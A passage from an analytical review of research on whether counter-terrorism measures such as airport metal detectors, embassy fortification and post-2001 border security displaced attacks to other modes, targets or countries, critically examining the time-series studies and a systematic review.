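From the last two rows, Dugan and colleagues conclude that the measures reduced non-terrorist hijackings but had no impact on terrorist ones. The second claim is too strong. Their best estimate is that the hazard of terrorist hijackings fell by almost half, but because they had only 123 terrorist cases, the 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, running from a fall of 76 per cent to a rise of 17 per cent. The data are compatible with a very large effect as well as with none.

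Testing whether terrorists responded less than other hijackers requires comparing the two coefficients. They differ by 0.352, with a standard error of about 0.45, which gives *z* = 0.78, below the 1.64 needed for conventional significance. If both groups had responded identically, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large more than 40 per cent of the time. Dugan and colleagues describe the support for a difference as weak.

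The model may also underestimate how much detectors deterred terrorists. Most terrorist hijackings began outside the United States, and Fahey and colleagues found that Lebanon was the most common starting point. Dugan and colleagues had no data on security outside the United States, and their detector variable switches from 0 to 1 everywhere in February 1973, although other countries installed detectors later and at different times. Some of the terrorists coded as facing metal detectors must have boarded at airports that had none.

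### Three measures in six weeks

The "metal detectors" variable covers universal screening, the agreement with Cuba and the armed police at checkpoints. Dugan and colleagues merged the three measures because they had no good way to separate their effects. A regression can separate the effects of two measures only by comparing times when one was in force without the other, and for screening and the police that period lasted six weeks.

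At the 1972 rate, hijackers would have made about three attempts on US airlines in those six weeks, but they made none. Minor notes that the only attempt on a scheduled US airline in 1973 came on 2 January, three days before universal screening began. This is consistent with screening working by itself, but hijackings came in clusters, so six weeks without one could also be luck. Because attempts had already stopped, the police and the agreement could not reduce them further, and the figures would be the same whether or not either measure would have worked well without screening.

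The effect of metal detectors is also hard to separate from that of earlier measures. Dugan and colleagues found no effect from the profile searches of August 1972 and left them out, but they warn that their 1973 variable may reflect those searches. They also suggest that the accumulation of policies may have mattered more than any single one.

Attempts to reach Cuba fell by about as much as attempts overall, although that estimate is imprecise. They should have fallen much more than others if the agreement with Cuba had been the main cause. The hazard also fell by 48 per cent for flights from other countries, which had no American police at their gates but gradually installed detectors. These results are limited evidence that detectors mattered more than the agreement or the police.

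The FAA's order for tighter screening in January 1972 applied only to American airports, but in the same model the hijacking hazard then fell by about 40 per cent for flights from other countries and rose for American flights. The order is unlikely to have caused this, so the policy variables probably also reflect other events from around the same dates. However, Dugan and colleagues found no significant effect when they replaced February 1973 with later dates, which makes it less likely that their main result reflects a gradual decline.

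CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime prevention methods, classes airport screening as "Promising". The rating relies on a review that pooled five studies and found about six fewer hijackings per unit of time. Four of the studies used data from between 1968 and 1988 and the fifth used data starting in 1970, so they largely measure the same fall in hijackings and do not independently confirm the result. Pooling them also does not separate the effect of the detectors from that of the police.

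There is strong evidence that the 1973 measures together sharply reduced hijackings of flights from American airports. Detectors probably account for most of the reduction, but nobody has reliably measured their share.

### How many deterred hijackers might have switched

Metal detectors could have prevented many hijackings while leaving few terrorists looking for another way to attack. Fahey and colleagues classify only nine of the 275 hijackings that began in the United States as terrorist. If the 41 to 60 hijackings in Landes's forecast had the same mix of motives, only one or two would have been terrorist attacks.

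Among non-terrorist hijackers, fugitives heading for Cuba had no use for another attack mode, though extortionists could have kidnapped someone for ransom instead. But Minor describes most non-terrorist hijackings as poorly planned and half-hearted, often prompted by news of an earlier hijacking or by how easy the crime looked. He thought these hijackers were unlikely to turn to other crimes.

Minor's figures show no clear increase in hijacking attempts on aircraft outside the scheduled airlines, although he thought some hijackers had moved to helicopters and small chartered planes, whose passengers did not go through screening. There were four such attempts on American aircraft in 1972, one in 1973 and four in 1974. The Federal Aviation Administration counted six hijackings of private and chartered aircraft in 1975. Numbers this small could easily vary by chance.

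In the data of Fahey and colleagues, about 15 per cent of hijackings outside the United States were terrorist, compared with about 3 per cent of those from American airports. If terrorists did switch from hijacking to other attack modes, most of the groups that switched had probably been using foreign airports. Those airports installed detectors later, and the evidence that the detectors deterred hijackers there is much weaker.

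## Measuring what happened to other kinds of attack

If terrorists replaced hijacking with other kinds of attack after 1973, those attacks should have become more frequent. The simplest check is to compare the number of transnational attacks before and after January 1973, using the State Department figures that Sandler tabulates, but the result depends on which years one compares.

| Years compared | Attacks per year before | Attacks per year after | Change |
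|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 and 1973 | 558 | 345 | −38% |
| 1970–1972 and 1973–1975 | 377 | 374 | −1% |
| 1968–1972 and 1973–1977 | 290 | 399 | +38% |

The comparisons disagree because transnational terrorism grew over the whole period and because attacks come in waves. Enders attributes the waves to copycat attacks, cycles of attack and counter-attack, and the savings from planning several attacks together, Bocchino reports in *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, another University of Alabama article. Groups also need time after a busy period to replace the people, weapons and money they have used up. To find a cross effect of screening, researchers have to separate it from the overall growth and the waves.

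### A model with two kinds of attack

Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, combined two statistical methods to do this. Vector autoregression (VAR) models several series together and lets each depend on its own past and on the past of the others. Intervention analysis estimates how a series changed after a dated event. With only two kinds of attack, hijackings (*H*) and kidnappings (*K*), and one quarter of memory, the combined model for quarter *t* is:

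*H*ₜ = a₁ + b₁₁*H*ₜ₋₁ + b₁₂*K*ₜ₋₁ + c₁*D*ₜ + e₁ₜ

*K*ₜ = a₂ + b₂₁*H*ₜ₋₁ + b₂₂*K*ₜ₋₁ + c₂*D*ₜ + e₂ₜ

*D* equals 0 in every quarter before January 1973 and 1 from then on. The *e* terms are the part of each quarter's count that the model does not explain.

| Coefficient | Meaning |
|---|---|
| a₁, a₂ | The starting level of each kind of attack |
| b₁₁, b₂₂ | How far a busy quarter carries over into the next quarter for the same kind of attack |
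| b₁₂ | How last quarter's kidnappings affect this quarter's hijackings |
| b₂₁ | How last quarter's hijackings affect this quarter's kidnappings |
| c₁ | The immediate own effect of screening, on hijackings |
| c₂ | The immediate cross effect of screening, on kidnappings |

Suppose that screening immediately cuts hijackings by six a quarter (c₁ = −6) and raises kidnappings by two (c₂ = 2). Let b₁₁ be 0.4, b₂₂ be 0.5 and b₁₂ be zero. Finally, let b₂₁ be −0.2, so that ten fewer hijackings in one quarter mean two more kidnappings in the next. The changes then build up over time:

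| Quarter after screening starts | Hijackings | Kidnappings | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | −6.0 | +2.0 | −4.0 |
| Second | −8.4 | +4.2 | −4.2 |
| Third | −9.4 | +5.8 | −3.6 |
| Fourth | −9.7 | +6.8 | −3.0 |
| Long run | −10.0 | +8.0 | −2.0 |

The long-run changes are the values at which both series settle. The change in hijackings is c₁ ÷ (1 − b₁₁), or −6 ÷ 0.6 = −10. The change in kidnappings is (c₂ + b₂₁ × −10) ÷ (1 − b₂₂), or (2 + 2) ÷ 0.5 = 8. If b₂₁ were zero, kidnappings would rise by only four in the long run, so half of the rise comes from the delayed response to the fall in hijackings.

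An evaluator who stopped after one quarter would conclude that screening prevents four attacks a quarter, twice the true long-run figure. It is plausible that screening affects other kinds of attack slowly, because terrorists may need months to rent safe houses and watch a victim.

The variable *D* suits a permanent measure such as screening. For a single event, analysts can use a variable that equals 1 in one quarter and 0 in all the others, and let the effect fade. Sandler reports, for example, that attacks on the United States and the United Kingdom rose immediately after the American air raid on Libya in April 1986 but returned to their old level within months. He suggests that terrorists brought forward attacks they had planned for later, which is displacement by time. Anyone who looked only at the lull that followed might have concluded that the raid had worked.

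The model does not measure switching directly. The coefficient c₂ captures every lasting change in kidnappings that began in early 1973 and that past attacks do not explain. If a new group took up kidnapping that winter for reasons unrelated to airports, its attacks would count towards the cross effect of screening.

### From separate series to a joint model

Economists first applied intervention analysis to one data series at a time. Lum, Kennedy and Sherley (2006), in *The Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism Strategies*, describe an early example by Jon Cauley and Eric Im from 1988. Cauley and Im used monthly data from 1968 to 1979 to examine airport screening, the embassy programme of 1976 and a United Nations convention on crimes against diplomats. Besides hijackings, they tracked attacks on diplomats, hostage-taking and barricade incidents, in which attackers seize a building and hold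 the people inside. They warned that screening might have pushed terrorists towards other kinds of attack.

The same three economists published two more papers in 1990, using data that ran into the late 1980s. In *Assessing the impact of terrorist-thwarting policies*, Enders, Sandler and Cauley (1990) compared metal detectors, embassy security, two American anti-terrorism laws of 1984 and the raid on Libya, and judged the detectors the most successful. Sandler reports an estimated immediate and permanent drop of almost 11 hijackings a quarter worldwide, from an average of just over 16 before 1973.

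*UN conventions, technology and retaliation in the fight against terrorism* (Sandler, Enders and Cauley, 1990) found that other kinds of hostage-taking increased after the detectors were introduced. It also found that international agreements had no discernible impact on terrorism, and its companion study found the 1984 laws ineffective. These null results give some confidence in the method, since it does not yield an effect for every date tested.

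Sandler and colleagues saw another kind of switching after the raid on Libya. Once the initial surge had passed, attacks that use a lot of resources fell for a sustained period, while threats and hoaxes became more common. These require very little, so groups that had used up their people and weapons could still make them.

Enders and Sandler brought the series together in 1993. They used quarterly data on transnational attacks from 1968 to 1988 and evaluated six policies. They found strong evidence of both substitutes and complements among attack modes. For airport screening, their abstract gives the direction of the changes and Sandler's later summary gives the size of three of them:

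| Kind of attack | Change per quarter after screening |
|---|---|
| Hijackings | 14 fewer |
| Other hostage incidents (kidnappings and barricade missions) | Almost 12 more |
| Assassinations | 7 more |
| Incidents involving diplomats | Fewer |
| Threats | Fewer |

The rises in hostage-taking and assassination are the main statistical evidence for substitution. The rise in kidnappings and barricade missions fits the budget model, since both provide hostages. The rise in assassinations is more surprising, because a dead victim is no use in a negotiation. Assassination is a poor replacement for a group that wanted prisoners released, though it may suit one that mainly wanted publicity.

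Threats and diplomatic incidents fell, which suggests that they are complements to hijacking rather than substitutes. The fall in threats is easier to explain, because a threat to seize a plane is less believable when hijackings rarely succeed. It is less clear why screening passengers would protect diplomats. Governments were paying more attention to diplomats' safety in those years, and the United Nations adopted its convention on crimes against them in December 1973. Sandler reports no significant fall in such crimes after the convention, but embassies may have taken their own precautions around the time airports installed detectors.

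### Whether the substitution was one for one

Bocchino's article greatly simplifies the finding. He writes that Enders found "a 1-1 substitution" from hijackings into other complex attacks such as kidnappings, so that the detectors changed the number of hijackings but not the number of terrorist incidents.

For hostage-taking alone, this is close to the 1993 estimates. Twelve extra hostage incidents for 14 fewer hijackings is a replacement rate of about 86 per cent. But the estimates also include seven more assassinations. Across the three types, that is 14 fewer attacks and 19 more, a net increase of five a quarter. The falls in threats and diplomatic incidents might equal or exceed that increase. The total could therefore have stayed the same, but only because several rises and falls happened to cancel out, not because one kidnapping replaced each hijacking.

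The estimated drop in hijackings is uncertain. The estimate rose from almost 11 in 1990 to 14 in 1993, even though two of the three economists were the same and they were studying the same event. If the lower figure is right, 12 extra hostage incidents would more than replace the lost hijackings.

Simple counts support the lower figure. Minor counted 62 hijacking attempts worldwide in 1972 and 22 in 1973, a fall of ten a quarter. Newman and Clarke's averages for 1971–1972 and 1973–1985 imply a fall of only seven a quarter. A fall of 14 from a base of 16 would leave about two hijackings a quarter, but there were clearly more. The 1993 estimate makes sense only if hijackings would otherwise have risen well above their earlier average, or if its data differ a good deal from the other counts.

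### Where the extra attacks could have come from

A more serious difficulty for the substitution argument is that the economists' series must include many hijackers who were not terrorists by stricter definitions. Its base of 16 hijackings a quarter is about as high as Landes's worldwide figures for hijackers of every kind, which average about 15 a quarter for 1968 to 1972. One likely reason these hijackers are included is that, as Sandler explains, a hijacking that starts in one country and ends in another counts as transnational, which brings in flights diverted to Cuba.

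Only 12 to 15 per cent of hijackings were terrorist in the data of Fahey and colleagues and of Dugan and colleagues. At that rate, about two of the 16 hijackings a quarter would have been terrorist. Even if screening had stopped all of these and every group had switched to other attacks, the groups would have had to replace about two hijackings with 19 kidnappings, barricade missions and assassinations.

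The budget model allows a group to swap one hijacking for several other attacks if the hijacking would have used far more resources. But a ratio of nine or ten to one is hard to believe, because Enders himself classes kidnappings with hijackings as logistically complex attacks. The terrorist share of hijackings may have been higher in the early 1970s than over the several decades that the two datasets cover. If it was a third, about five hijackings a quarter would have had to be replaced by 19 other attacks, which is still nearly four for each.

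A large part of the rise in hostage-taking and assassination probably had causes other than airport screening. Transnational terrorism was already growing before 1973, from 125 attacks in 1968 to 309 in 1970 and 558 in 1972. A few terrorist groups may well have switched from hijacking to kidnapping, but they are unlikely to account for the whole increase.

### What the Campbell review added

Lum and colleagues tried to collect every sound evaluation of a counter-terrorism measure for the Campbell Collaboration, which publishes systematic reviews of social policy. They found more than 20,000 documents on terrorism, but only 354 appeared to discuss an evaluation. They read the most promising of these and judged that ten used at least a moderately rigorous design. They set aside three medical studies, on smallpox vaccination, nerve-agent treatment and anthrax testing, which left seven.

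Most of the seven studies examined several measures or several kinds of attack, so they yielded 86 separate findings. Sorted by statistical significance, the findings on five types of measure look like this:

| Measure | Terrorism fell | No significant change | Terrorism rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airport screening | 12 | 3 | 13 |
| Embassy fortification and protection of diplomats | 3 | 19 | 6 |
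| More severe or more certain punishment | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| UN resolutions and conventions | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Military strikes | 0 | 5 | 6 |

For airport screening, all 12 declines are in hijackings and all 13 increases are in other attacks. The split looks like powerful evidence for substitution. (The two declines in the row for UN resolutions concern a resolution against hijacking that also supported metal detectors, so they may be the same fall in hijackings under another name.)

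But the 28 airport findings come from only five studies, and the review counts the immediate and long-run versions of an effect as separate findings, so they are not 28 independent tests. The reviewers' chart of the airport results has only 16 rows, with the long-run version of an effect plotted above the immediate one, so 12 of the 28 findings are second versions of effects already counted. Counting this way in the VAR example above would give two findings of fewer hijackings and two of more kidnappings, all from one model and one set of data.

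Fifteen of the 16 rows come from four studies by various combinations of Cauley, Enders, Sandler and Im, and the other comes from Landes. The four studies all use Edward Mickolus's chronologies of terrorist incidents, which later became the ITERATE database. If Mickolus's sources began to report kidnappings more fully in 1973, all four studies would show a rise in kidnappings. Most importantly, every study examines the same event, the introduction of universal screening, so further studies with different models would still be based on only one case.

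The review also pools the estimates into averages, weighted so that more precise estimates count for more:

| Outcome | Weighted average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Hijackings | −6.25 | −8.79 to −3.14 |
| Other attacks | +6.75 | +3.68 to +9.82 |
| All findings together | −0.96 | −2.91 to +1.00 |

(The interval for hijackings is not centred on its average, so one of those three numbers is probably a misprint. The likely corrections all still exclude zero.)

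Lum and colleagues write that in the last row the beneficial and harmful effects "cancel each other out". That row is an average of findings, so it doesn't show that screening left the total number of attacks unchanged. The three main estimates from 1993 are −14, +12 and +7. They add up to five more attacks a quarter, while their average is an increase of about 1.7. Including the 1990 estimate of −11 for hijackings changes the average to a decrease of 1.5, but only because the fall in hijackings is then counted twice.

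The studies also use different units. Cauley and Im estimated changes per month and the others per quarter, and a fall of four a month is the same as a fall of 12 a quarter. One study counted incidents with deaths or injuries instead of kinds of attack, so the same bombing could appear in more than one outcome. A standard test gave a value of 840, when about 59 would be normal if all the findings in the review measured the same underlying effect. The reviewers warn repeatedly that they offer the averages only as an illustration.

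The tally also seems to leave out a benefit. Enders and Sandler found that diplomatic incidents fell after screening began, but the review's airport findings show declines only in hijackings. This may be because the reviewers took their figures from only one of the three models in the 1993 paper. The omission makes the pattern of substitution look neater than the one the paper describes.

CrimeSolutions, which bases its rating of airport screening on this review, says only that the rise in other attacks "may suggest" displacement.

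### Few quarters and a crowded year

The joint model has many coefficients to estimate from a small dataset. There are 84 quarters from 1968 to 1988, and only 20 of them come before universal screening. A model with five kinds of attack, two quarters of lags and six policies would have 17 coefficients in each equation (ten for past attacks, six for policies and a constant), estimated from at most 84 observations. Only 15 quarters passed between the start of screening and the embassy programme of October 1976. After that, the model has to divide any further change between the two measures, so its long-run estimate for screening depends heavily on its assumptions about how effects build up.

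Small counts make matters worse, because one active group can double the figure when a kind of attack occurs only a few times a quarter. The linear model in the two equations above also treats the effect of screening as a fixed number of attacks. If screening removes 14 hijackings from every quarter, the model will predict fewer than zero hijackings in any quarter that would otherwise have had ten. Models designed for counts avoid this by estimating a percentage change. The choice of model could matter a great deal for kidnappings, because a rise of 12 is a much larger percentage change in a quiet quarter than in a busy one.

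A model with a single switch in January 1973 could also count part of a recovery in Palestinian attacks as a cross effect. The Palestinian group Black September killed Israeli athletes at the Munich Olympics in September 1972, and Israel responded by bombing Palestinian bases. Sandler summarises a study by Brophy-Baermann and Conybeare which found that such raids suppressed terrorism only briefly, and that attacks returned to their old average within three quarters. Palestinian attacks could therefore have been recovering until the middle of 1973, just as American airports began screening everyone.

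Munich was a hostage-taking televised around the world. If terrorists copy attacks that win publicity, as Enders believes, some groups may have started taking hostages because of Munich rather than metal detectors. In October 1973 Egypt and Syria went to war with Israel, which changed the aims and circumstances of several groups that had hijacked aircraft. A VAR can allow for waves that resemble earlier ones, but 20 quarters of data contain too few waves to estimate what would have happened in a year like 1973 without screening.

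Airports outside the United States adopted detectors at different times, which in principle allows a much better test. If kidnappings by local groups rose in each country shortly after its own airports began screening, a single event such as Munich or the October war could not easily explain the pattern. The studies in the Campbell review cannot make this comparison because they use January 1973 as the date for the whole world.

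### Tests by criminologists

Criminologists studied the question later, with different data. *Unstoppable?* (Hsu 2011), a doctoral dissertation at the University at Albany, used the Global Terrorism Database to examine three measures that made particular attacks harder. For each measure, Hsu tested whether terrorists changed their weapons, targets or type of attack. His method, ARIMA, forecasts a series from its past values and past forecasting errors, then estimates how far the series departed from that pattern after the measure began. It handles one series at a time, as the economists' studies did before 1993.

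Hsu concluded that the measures worked and that in most cases they did not lead to displacement. The database's improving coverage in the 1970s makes this result somewhat more persuasive, because it should have produced an apparent rise in other attacks even if nobody had switched. Hsu mostly found no such rise, although ARIMA models can remove a steady upward trend before they test for a sudden change.

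However, the lack of a statistically significant rise does not show that there was no rise. Hsu had only three years of data from before universal screening, and could easily have missed a rise as small as the one in the four-mode example of the budget model. Newman, who co-wrote the police guide that plays down displacement, also supervised Hsu's dissertation, so the criminologists' evidence, like the economists', comes from a small circle.

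Hsu and the criminologist Robert Apel then looked more closely at metal detectors, following only terrorist groups that had attacked aviation before the detectors arrived. If screening caused substitution, these groups should have switched to other kinds of attack. This restriction deals with the worst problem in the economists' estimates because it excludes fugitives who hijacked planes to reach Havana, as well as groups that had never attacked aviation and so had no hijackings to replace.

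Hsu and Apel found a mixture. Their time-series models showed displacement towards some alternatives and diffusion of benefits to others, so that some attacks outside aviation became more common and others less so. The mixture ran across all three of the outcomes they examined:

| Outcome | What a switch would look like | What Hsu and Apel found |
|---|---|---|
| Attack mode | Kidnapping or bombing in place of hijacking | A mixture of displacement and diffusion |
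| Type of target | Businesses or officials in place of airlines | A mixture of displacement and diffusion |
| Weapon | Explosives in place of guns | A mixture of displacement and diffusion |

This is inconsistent with both one-for-one substitution, which would require increases in other attacks to offset the fall in hijackings, and the view that displacement can be ignored. It is closer to the 1993 paper's findings than popular accounts of the two studies suggest, since Enders and Sandler also found that some attacks rose and others fell. In a University of Houston–Clear Lake research brief, Hsu cites the 2015 study to argue that displacement is not inevitable and that the evidence for it is too limited to call it well established.

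Hsu and Apel's design has its own weaknesses. Groups that attacked aircraft in the early 1970s were probably near the height of their activity, and many would have become less active within a few years whatever airports did. That decline could look like diffusion of benefits. Better record-keeping would raise the number of recorded attacks, which could look like displacement. Hsu and Apel also tested many outcomes, a few of which would probably show a significant rise or fall by chance. Their study makes it likely that some groups changed how they attacked after 1973, but it does not establish that other attacks replaced most of the lost hijackings.

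## Embassies and borders: shifts to softer targets and other countries

Terrorists who give up on a fortified embassy may attack other people or move to another country. Researchers need to sort targets into three groups to detect such a shift.

The *protected set* contains the targets the defence covers, such as US embassies and consulates. The *likeliest alternatives* are targets that would serve the same attackers almost as well, such as American diplomats on their way to work or American companies abroad. The *comparison set* contains targets that these attackers have little reason to switch to, but where attacks follow the same worldwide trends. If attacks on the alternatives grow faster than attacks on the comparison set after the defence begins, some of the extra attacks may have been displaced from the protected set.

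### American diplomats after 1976

Sandler reports that attacks on US diplomatic targets fell from about eight a quarter before October 1976 to just over three afterwards, but that terrorists then assassinated more diplomats and military staff outside the protected compounds. In their 1993 VAR, Enders and Sandler also found that, in the long run, fortification reduced barricade missions but increased assassinations. This makes sense because walls and guards make it harder to seize an embassy but don't protect an ambassador who is travelling outside it. Enders and colleagues had also found in 1990 that the fortification programme put diplomats from other countries at somewhat greater risk.

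Sandler reprints the State Department's yearly totals, which can be used to check roughly whether attacks shifted to other American targets. The table below combines these totals with his averages for diplomatic targets, multiplied by four.

| Targets | Attacks per year, 1973–1976 | Attacks per year, 1977–1980 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| US diplomatic (protected set) | about 32 | about 13 | −60% |
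| Other American (alternatives) | about 120 | about 162 | +35% |
| Non-American (comparison set) | 243 | 296 | +22% |

If attacks on other American targets had grown by only 22 per cent, there would have been about 16 fewer of them a year. Displacement could therefore account for most of the drop in attacks on diplomatic targets, but much of the excess comes from one bad year, 1978, and without it the figure falls to about six. The diplomatic averages also probably cover longer periods than the other figures, and the comparison set includes the foreign diplomats who seem to have faced greater risk.

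Assassinations outside embassies were too rare to offset most of the drop in attacks on diplomatic targets. According to American City & County's *American embassy staff still vulnerable targets*, terrorists have attacked 32 embassy officials outside embassies since 1968. These attacks were unusually deadly, killing 23 of the officials, but there was only about one a year at most, while diplomatic targets saw almost 20 fewer attacks a year. The count omits the military staff whom Sandler includes, so the true number of displaced attacks could be higher.

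The results in the Campbell review by Lum and colleagues are much less definite. Of its 28 findings on embassies and diplomats, 19 showed no significant change, probably mainly because most of the findings do not concern attacks on embassies. The economists' models mostly track each kind of attack against all targets worldwide, including kinds such as hijackings that fortifying embassies was not expected to affect. Even for the relevant kinds of attack, the effect is easy to miss in worldwide totals. A drop of five attacks a quarter is large when the starting number is eight, but small when it is 114, the average number of transnational attacks per quarter in 1976.

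Another time-series analysis, which its researchers call preliminary, also found a fall in attacks on US diplomatic targets, but attacks on other American interests fell as well. In the State Department's totals, however, attacks on all US interests rose from about 152 to 175 a year. The result may depend on the database and on how the model accounts for the general growth of terrorism in the 1970s.

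Embassy security improved gradually, so dating the change to October 1976 is also a simplification. The U.S. State Department's *History of the Bureau of Diplomatic Security* describes an embassy in Baghdad with low walls, large windows, parking around the building and gates left open all day. Many other embassies were similar, and those in crowded city centres were harder and more expensive to upgrade. Attacks in Tehran, Islamabad, Beirut and Kuwait between 1979 and 1983 sped up the work. In a model with a single switch in 1976, the estimated effect of the first programme may therefore include the effects of improvements made years later.

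### The bombings of 1998 and their aftermath

In August 1998 al-Qaeda bombed the US embassies in Nairobi and Dar es Salaam at almost the same time. According to Sandler, the bombs killed 291 people and injured almost 5,000. The official reviews, summarised in the Congressional Research Service's *Diplomatic Security and the Role of Congress* (2019), found that the State Department's emergency planning guidance did not address vehicle bombs and that the government was spending too little on security. The early programme had made embassies harder to enter, but attackers with a truck bomb did not need to get inside. Congress responded by passing the Secure Embassy Construction and Counterterrorism Act of 1999.

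*Violent Mediation*, a student project at Loyola University Chicago, examines 555 attacks on US diplomatic missions between 1970 and 2019 from the Global Terrorism Database and treats 1998 as the turning point. It argues that terrorists chose diplomats before 1998 because diplomats were almost as prominent as military targets but much less well protected, and that terrorists turned to civilians once security improved. Attacks on American diplomats did not rise when terrorism surged worldwide in 2011. A 2024 journal article on the same 555 attacks concludes that diplomats were no longer a viable target after 1998.

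The evidence for a turning point is weaker than this suggests. Attacks on diplomats had been falling since the early 1990s, along with terrorism in general. In the State Department's figures, transnational attacks of all kinds dropped from 565 in 1991 to 304 in 1997. The 2011 comparison is also weak evidence. Most terrorist attacks in those years were in countries with a civil war, and a local group that starts bombing markets and police stations has not necessarily switched from attacking American embassies. To show displacement to civilians, researchers would need to find groups that had attacked diplomats before 1998 and see whom they attacked later.

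Attacks on American missions also continued. Eoyang and Peritz (2013) counted 21 diplomatic posts attacked since 2001 in *Attacks on American Diplomatic Facilities Since 2001*, though most attacks killed no Americans. The Congressional Research Service found that about 337 security incidents between 2006 and 2016, or 69 per cent of the total, took place in 12 countries that the State Department later told Americans not to visit. The incidents range from vandalism to attacks with many deaths. Because so many occurred in a few countries, closing one embassy in a war zone could lower the worldwide figure more than building better walls everywhere else.

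Changes in motive could also affect the figures. Milton (2017) argues in *Dangerous Work* that terrorists single out American diplomats more often in countries where the United States pursues certain foreign policies. A change of policy could therefore raise or lower the number of attacks even if security stayed the same.

### Whether hardened targets face deadlier attacks

Attackers who still want to hit a fortified target may use more force. A group that once needed only two gunmen to enter an embassy might now use a large bomb, so stronger protection could lead to fewer attacks but more casualties.

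Hsu and the criminologist David McDowall tested this with data on aviation and US diplomatic targets from 1970 to 2001. Their main finding, according to the University at Albany's *Can Terror Prevention Strategies Backfire?* (2017), was that attacks on these targets did not become deadlier after security improved. This suggests that most attackers did not respond to stronger protection with greater force.

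However, Hsu and McDowall counted attacks with at least one confirmed casualty other than the terrorists. By that measure, the Nairobi bombing counts the same as a shooting that wounds one guard, so the result does not rule out a shift towards a few very large attacks, which would matter most for total harm. Such attacks are also so rare that 31 years of data may contain too few of them to reveal a trend.

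*Suicide Attacks and Hard Targets* suggests that militants may respond to stronger security with more forceful methods. Using between 22,000 and 170,000 attacks from 1970 to 2016, it finds that militants use suicide attacks more often against hard targets than against soft ones, and succeed more often when they do. Foreign military intervention does not explain the pattern. The finding need not contradict Hsu and McDowall, because the paper compares different targets instead of following the same targets before and after security improves. The hard targets are also largely military, and an army base may attract suicide bombers because of what it represents as well as because it is well defended.

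### Where attacks moved after September 2001

Tighter security in rich countries after 11 September 2001 may have pushed attacks into poorer ones. Enders and Sandler (2005), in *Distribution of Transnational Terrorism Among Countries by Income Classes and Geography*, looked for such a shift in ITERATE data from 1968 to 2003. They sorted attacks by the income and region of the country where each began, and separately by whether the target was American and whether anyone was hurt or killed.

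| Transnational attacks per quarter | Nine quarters before | Nine quarters after |
|---|---|---|
| In low-income countries | 33.1 | 26.3 |
| In high-income countries | 5.6 | 12.9 |
| In the Western Hemisphere | 12.3 | 5.3 |
| In Africa | 9.4 | 2.4 |
| In Europe | 6.3 | 10.8 |
| In Asia | 7.8 | 13.0 |
| In the Middle East | 4.8 | 15.0 |
| On US targets anywhere | 16.7 | 24.1 |
| On US targets, with casualties | 2.6 | 9.4 |

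The first two rows show a shift from poor countries to rich ones. But casualty-causing attacks on US targets in poor countries rose from 1.9 to 6.7 a quarter. Overall, attacks became more common in the Middle East and Asia, and much less common in Africa and the Americas.

Averages over nine quarters can be misleading, so Enders and Sandler also used intervention analysis. Their model allows for two earlier shifts, the rise of religious fundamentalist terrorism from late 1979 and the end of the Cold War. They still found no general move from rich countries to poor ones. They estimate a lasting increase of 4.6 casualty attacks a quarter on US targets worldwide, including 3.5 in poor countries. Attacks on US targets also rose significantly in the Middle East.

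Enders and Sandler suggest that terrorists found it easier to stay near their own bases and attack Americans there, since they had supporters nearby and did not need to cross guarded borders. American security measures may have encouraged this, but there were hardly any transnational attacks on American soil to displace. According to Sandler, there were none in 1998, one in 1999 and none in 2000. Security at home can explain the increase abroad only if terrorists would otherwise have attacked the United States far more often than they had before 2001. That is possible, given al-Qaeda's ambitions, but the data cannot confirm it.

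War is at least as plausible a cause. The United States invaded Afghanistan in October 2001 and Iraq in March 2003, which gave armed groups in both regions new grievances and many more Americans to attack. ITERATE leaves out roadside bombings of the occupying forces in Iraq but includes kidnappings of foreign workers there.

By contrast, *A Time-Series Analysis of Terrorism* (Hsu, Vásquez and McDowall, 2018) found that attacks within the United States and attacks on US targets elsewhere both fell significantly after September 2001. If terrorists had moved abroad, attacks elsewhere should have risen as domestic attacks fell. The study used a vector autoregression (VAR) of the two series from 1994 to 2013.

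Their explanation is that few terrorists had planned attacks in the United States that they could move elsewhere. Most foreign groups that hate the United States are busy with conflicts in their own countries and mainly attack local targets. Only a handful have ever carried out attacks in another country. Tighter American borders therefore did not disrupt most groups' plans or force them to find other targets.

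The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Enders and Sandler found a clear worldwide increase only in attacks on US targets that caused casualties. Their estimate for all attacks on US targets was significant only in rich countries. They also had just over two years of data after September 2001, while Hsu and colleagues had twelve, so a short-lived surge could look lasting in the earlier study. Hsu and colleagues also used a different database, the Global Terrorism Database, which includes attacks within the United States by American extremists, who had little reason to go abroad when security tightened. Including these attacks makes the 2018 study a weaker test of whether foreign terrorists moved.

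In a later study, *A Deadlier Post-9/11 Terrorism Landscape for the USA Abroad* (2020), the same three criminologists, Hsu, Vásquez and McDowall, examined how deadly the remaining attacks were. Before October 2001, 23 per cent of attacks on US targets abroad killed someone. Afterwards about 64 per cent did, a rise of 41 percentage points. Without Iraq and Afghanistan, the rise was 18 points, still statistically significant. Among attacks on non-American targets, which they used for comparison, the fatal share did not change significantly.

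Leaving out the two main war zones therefore removes more than half of the increase. The remaining 18 points are harder to dismiss, particularly because attacks on non-American targets show no similar change. In Enders and Sandler's averages, which come from a different database, the share of attacks on US targets with casualties also rose, from 16 to 39 per cent.

Hsu and colleagues interpret the change as an unintended effect of American counterterrorism, which may have left only the deadliest attacks worth the effort. But a higher share of fatal attacks does not necessarily mean more deaths. Suppose terrorists carry out 100 attacks a year and 23 are fatal. If security then stops 64 of the 77 non-fatal attacks and none of the fatal ones, the fatal share rises from 23 to 64 per cent, although the number of fatal attacks stays the same. To find out whether Americans abroad were in more danger,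 researchers also need the numbers of fatal attacks and deaths.

### The West Bank barrier

Israel began building a barrier between its territory and the West Bank in 2002, during the second intifada. It is mostly a fence with sensors, a ditch and patrol roads, plus some concrete wall and dozens of checkpoints. Because the sections opened at different times, researchers can test whether attackers moved from finished sections to unfinished ones.

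*The Situational Prevention of Terrorism* (Perry, Apel and colleagues, 2016) analyses Israel Security Agency records of 17,706 attacks from the West Bank between 1999 and 2011. The Global Terrorism Database lists only 1,236 for the same period, even though it also counts attacks from Gaza. It misses so many small attacks that a switch from suicide bombs to petrol bombs would barely show.

Suicide bombings in Israel had almost stopped by early 2005, when only half of the barrier was complete. They had made up less than 5 per cent of attacks in 2002–2006 but caused more than half of the deaths. Perry and colleagues looked for displacement in two places:

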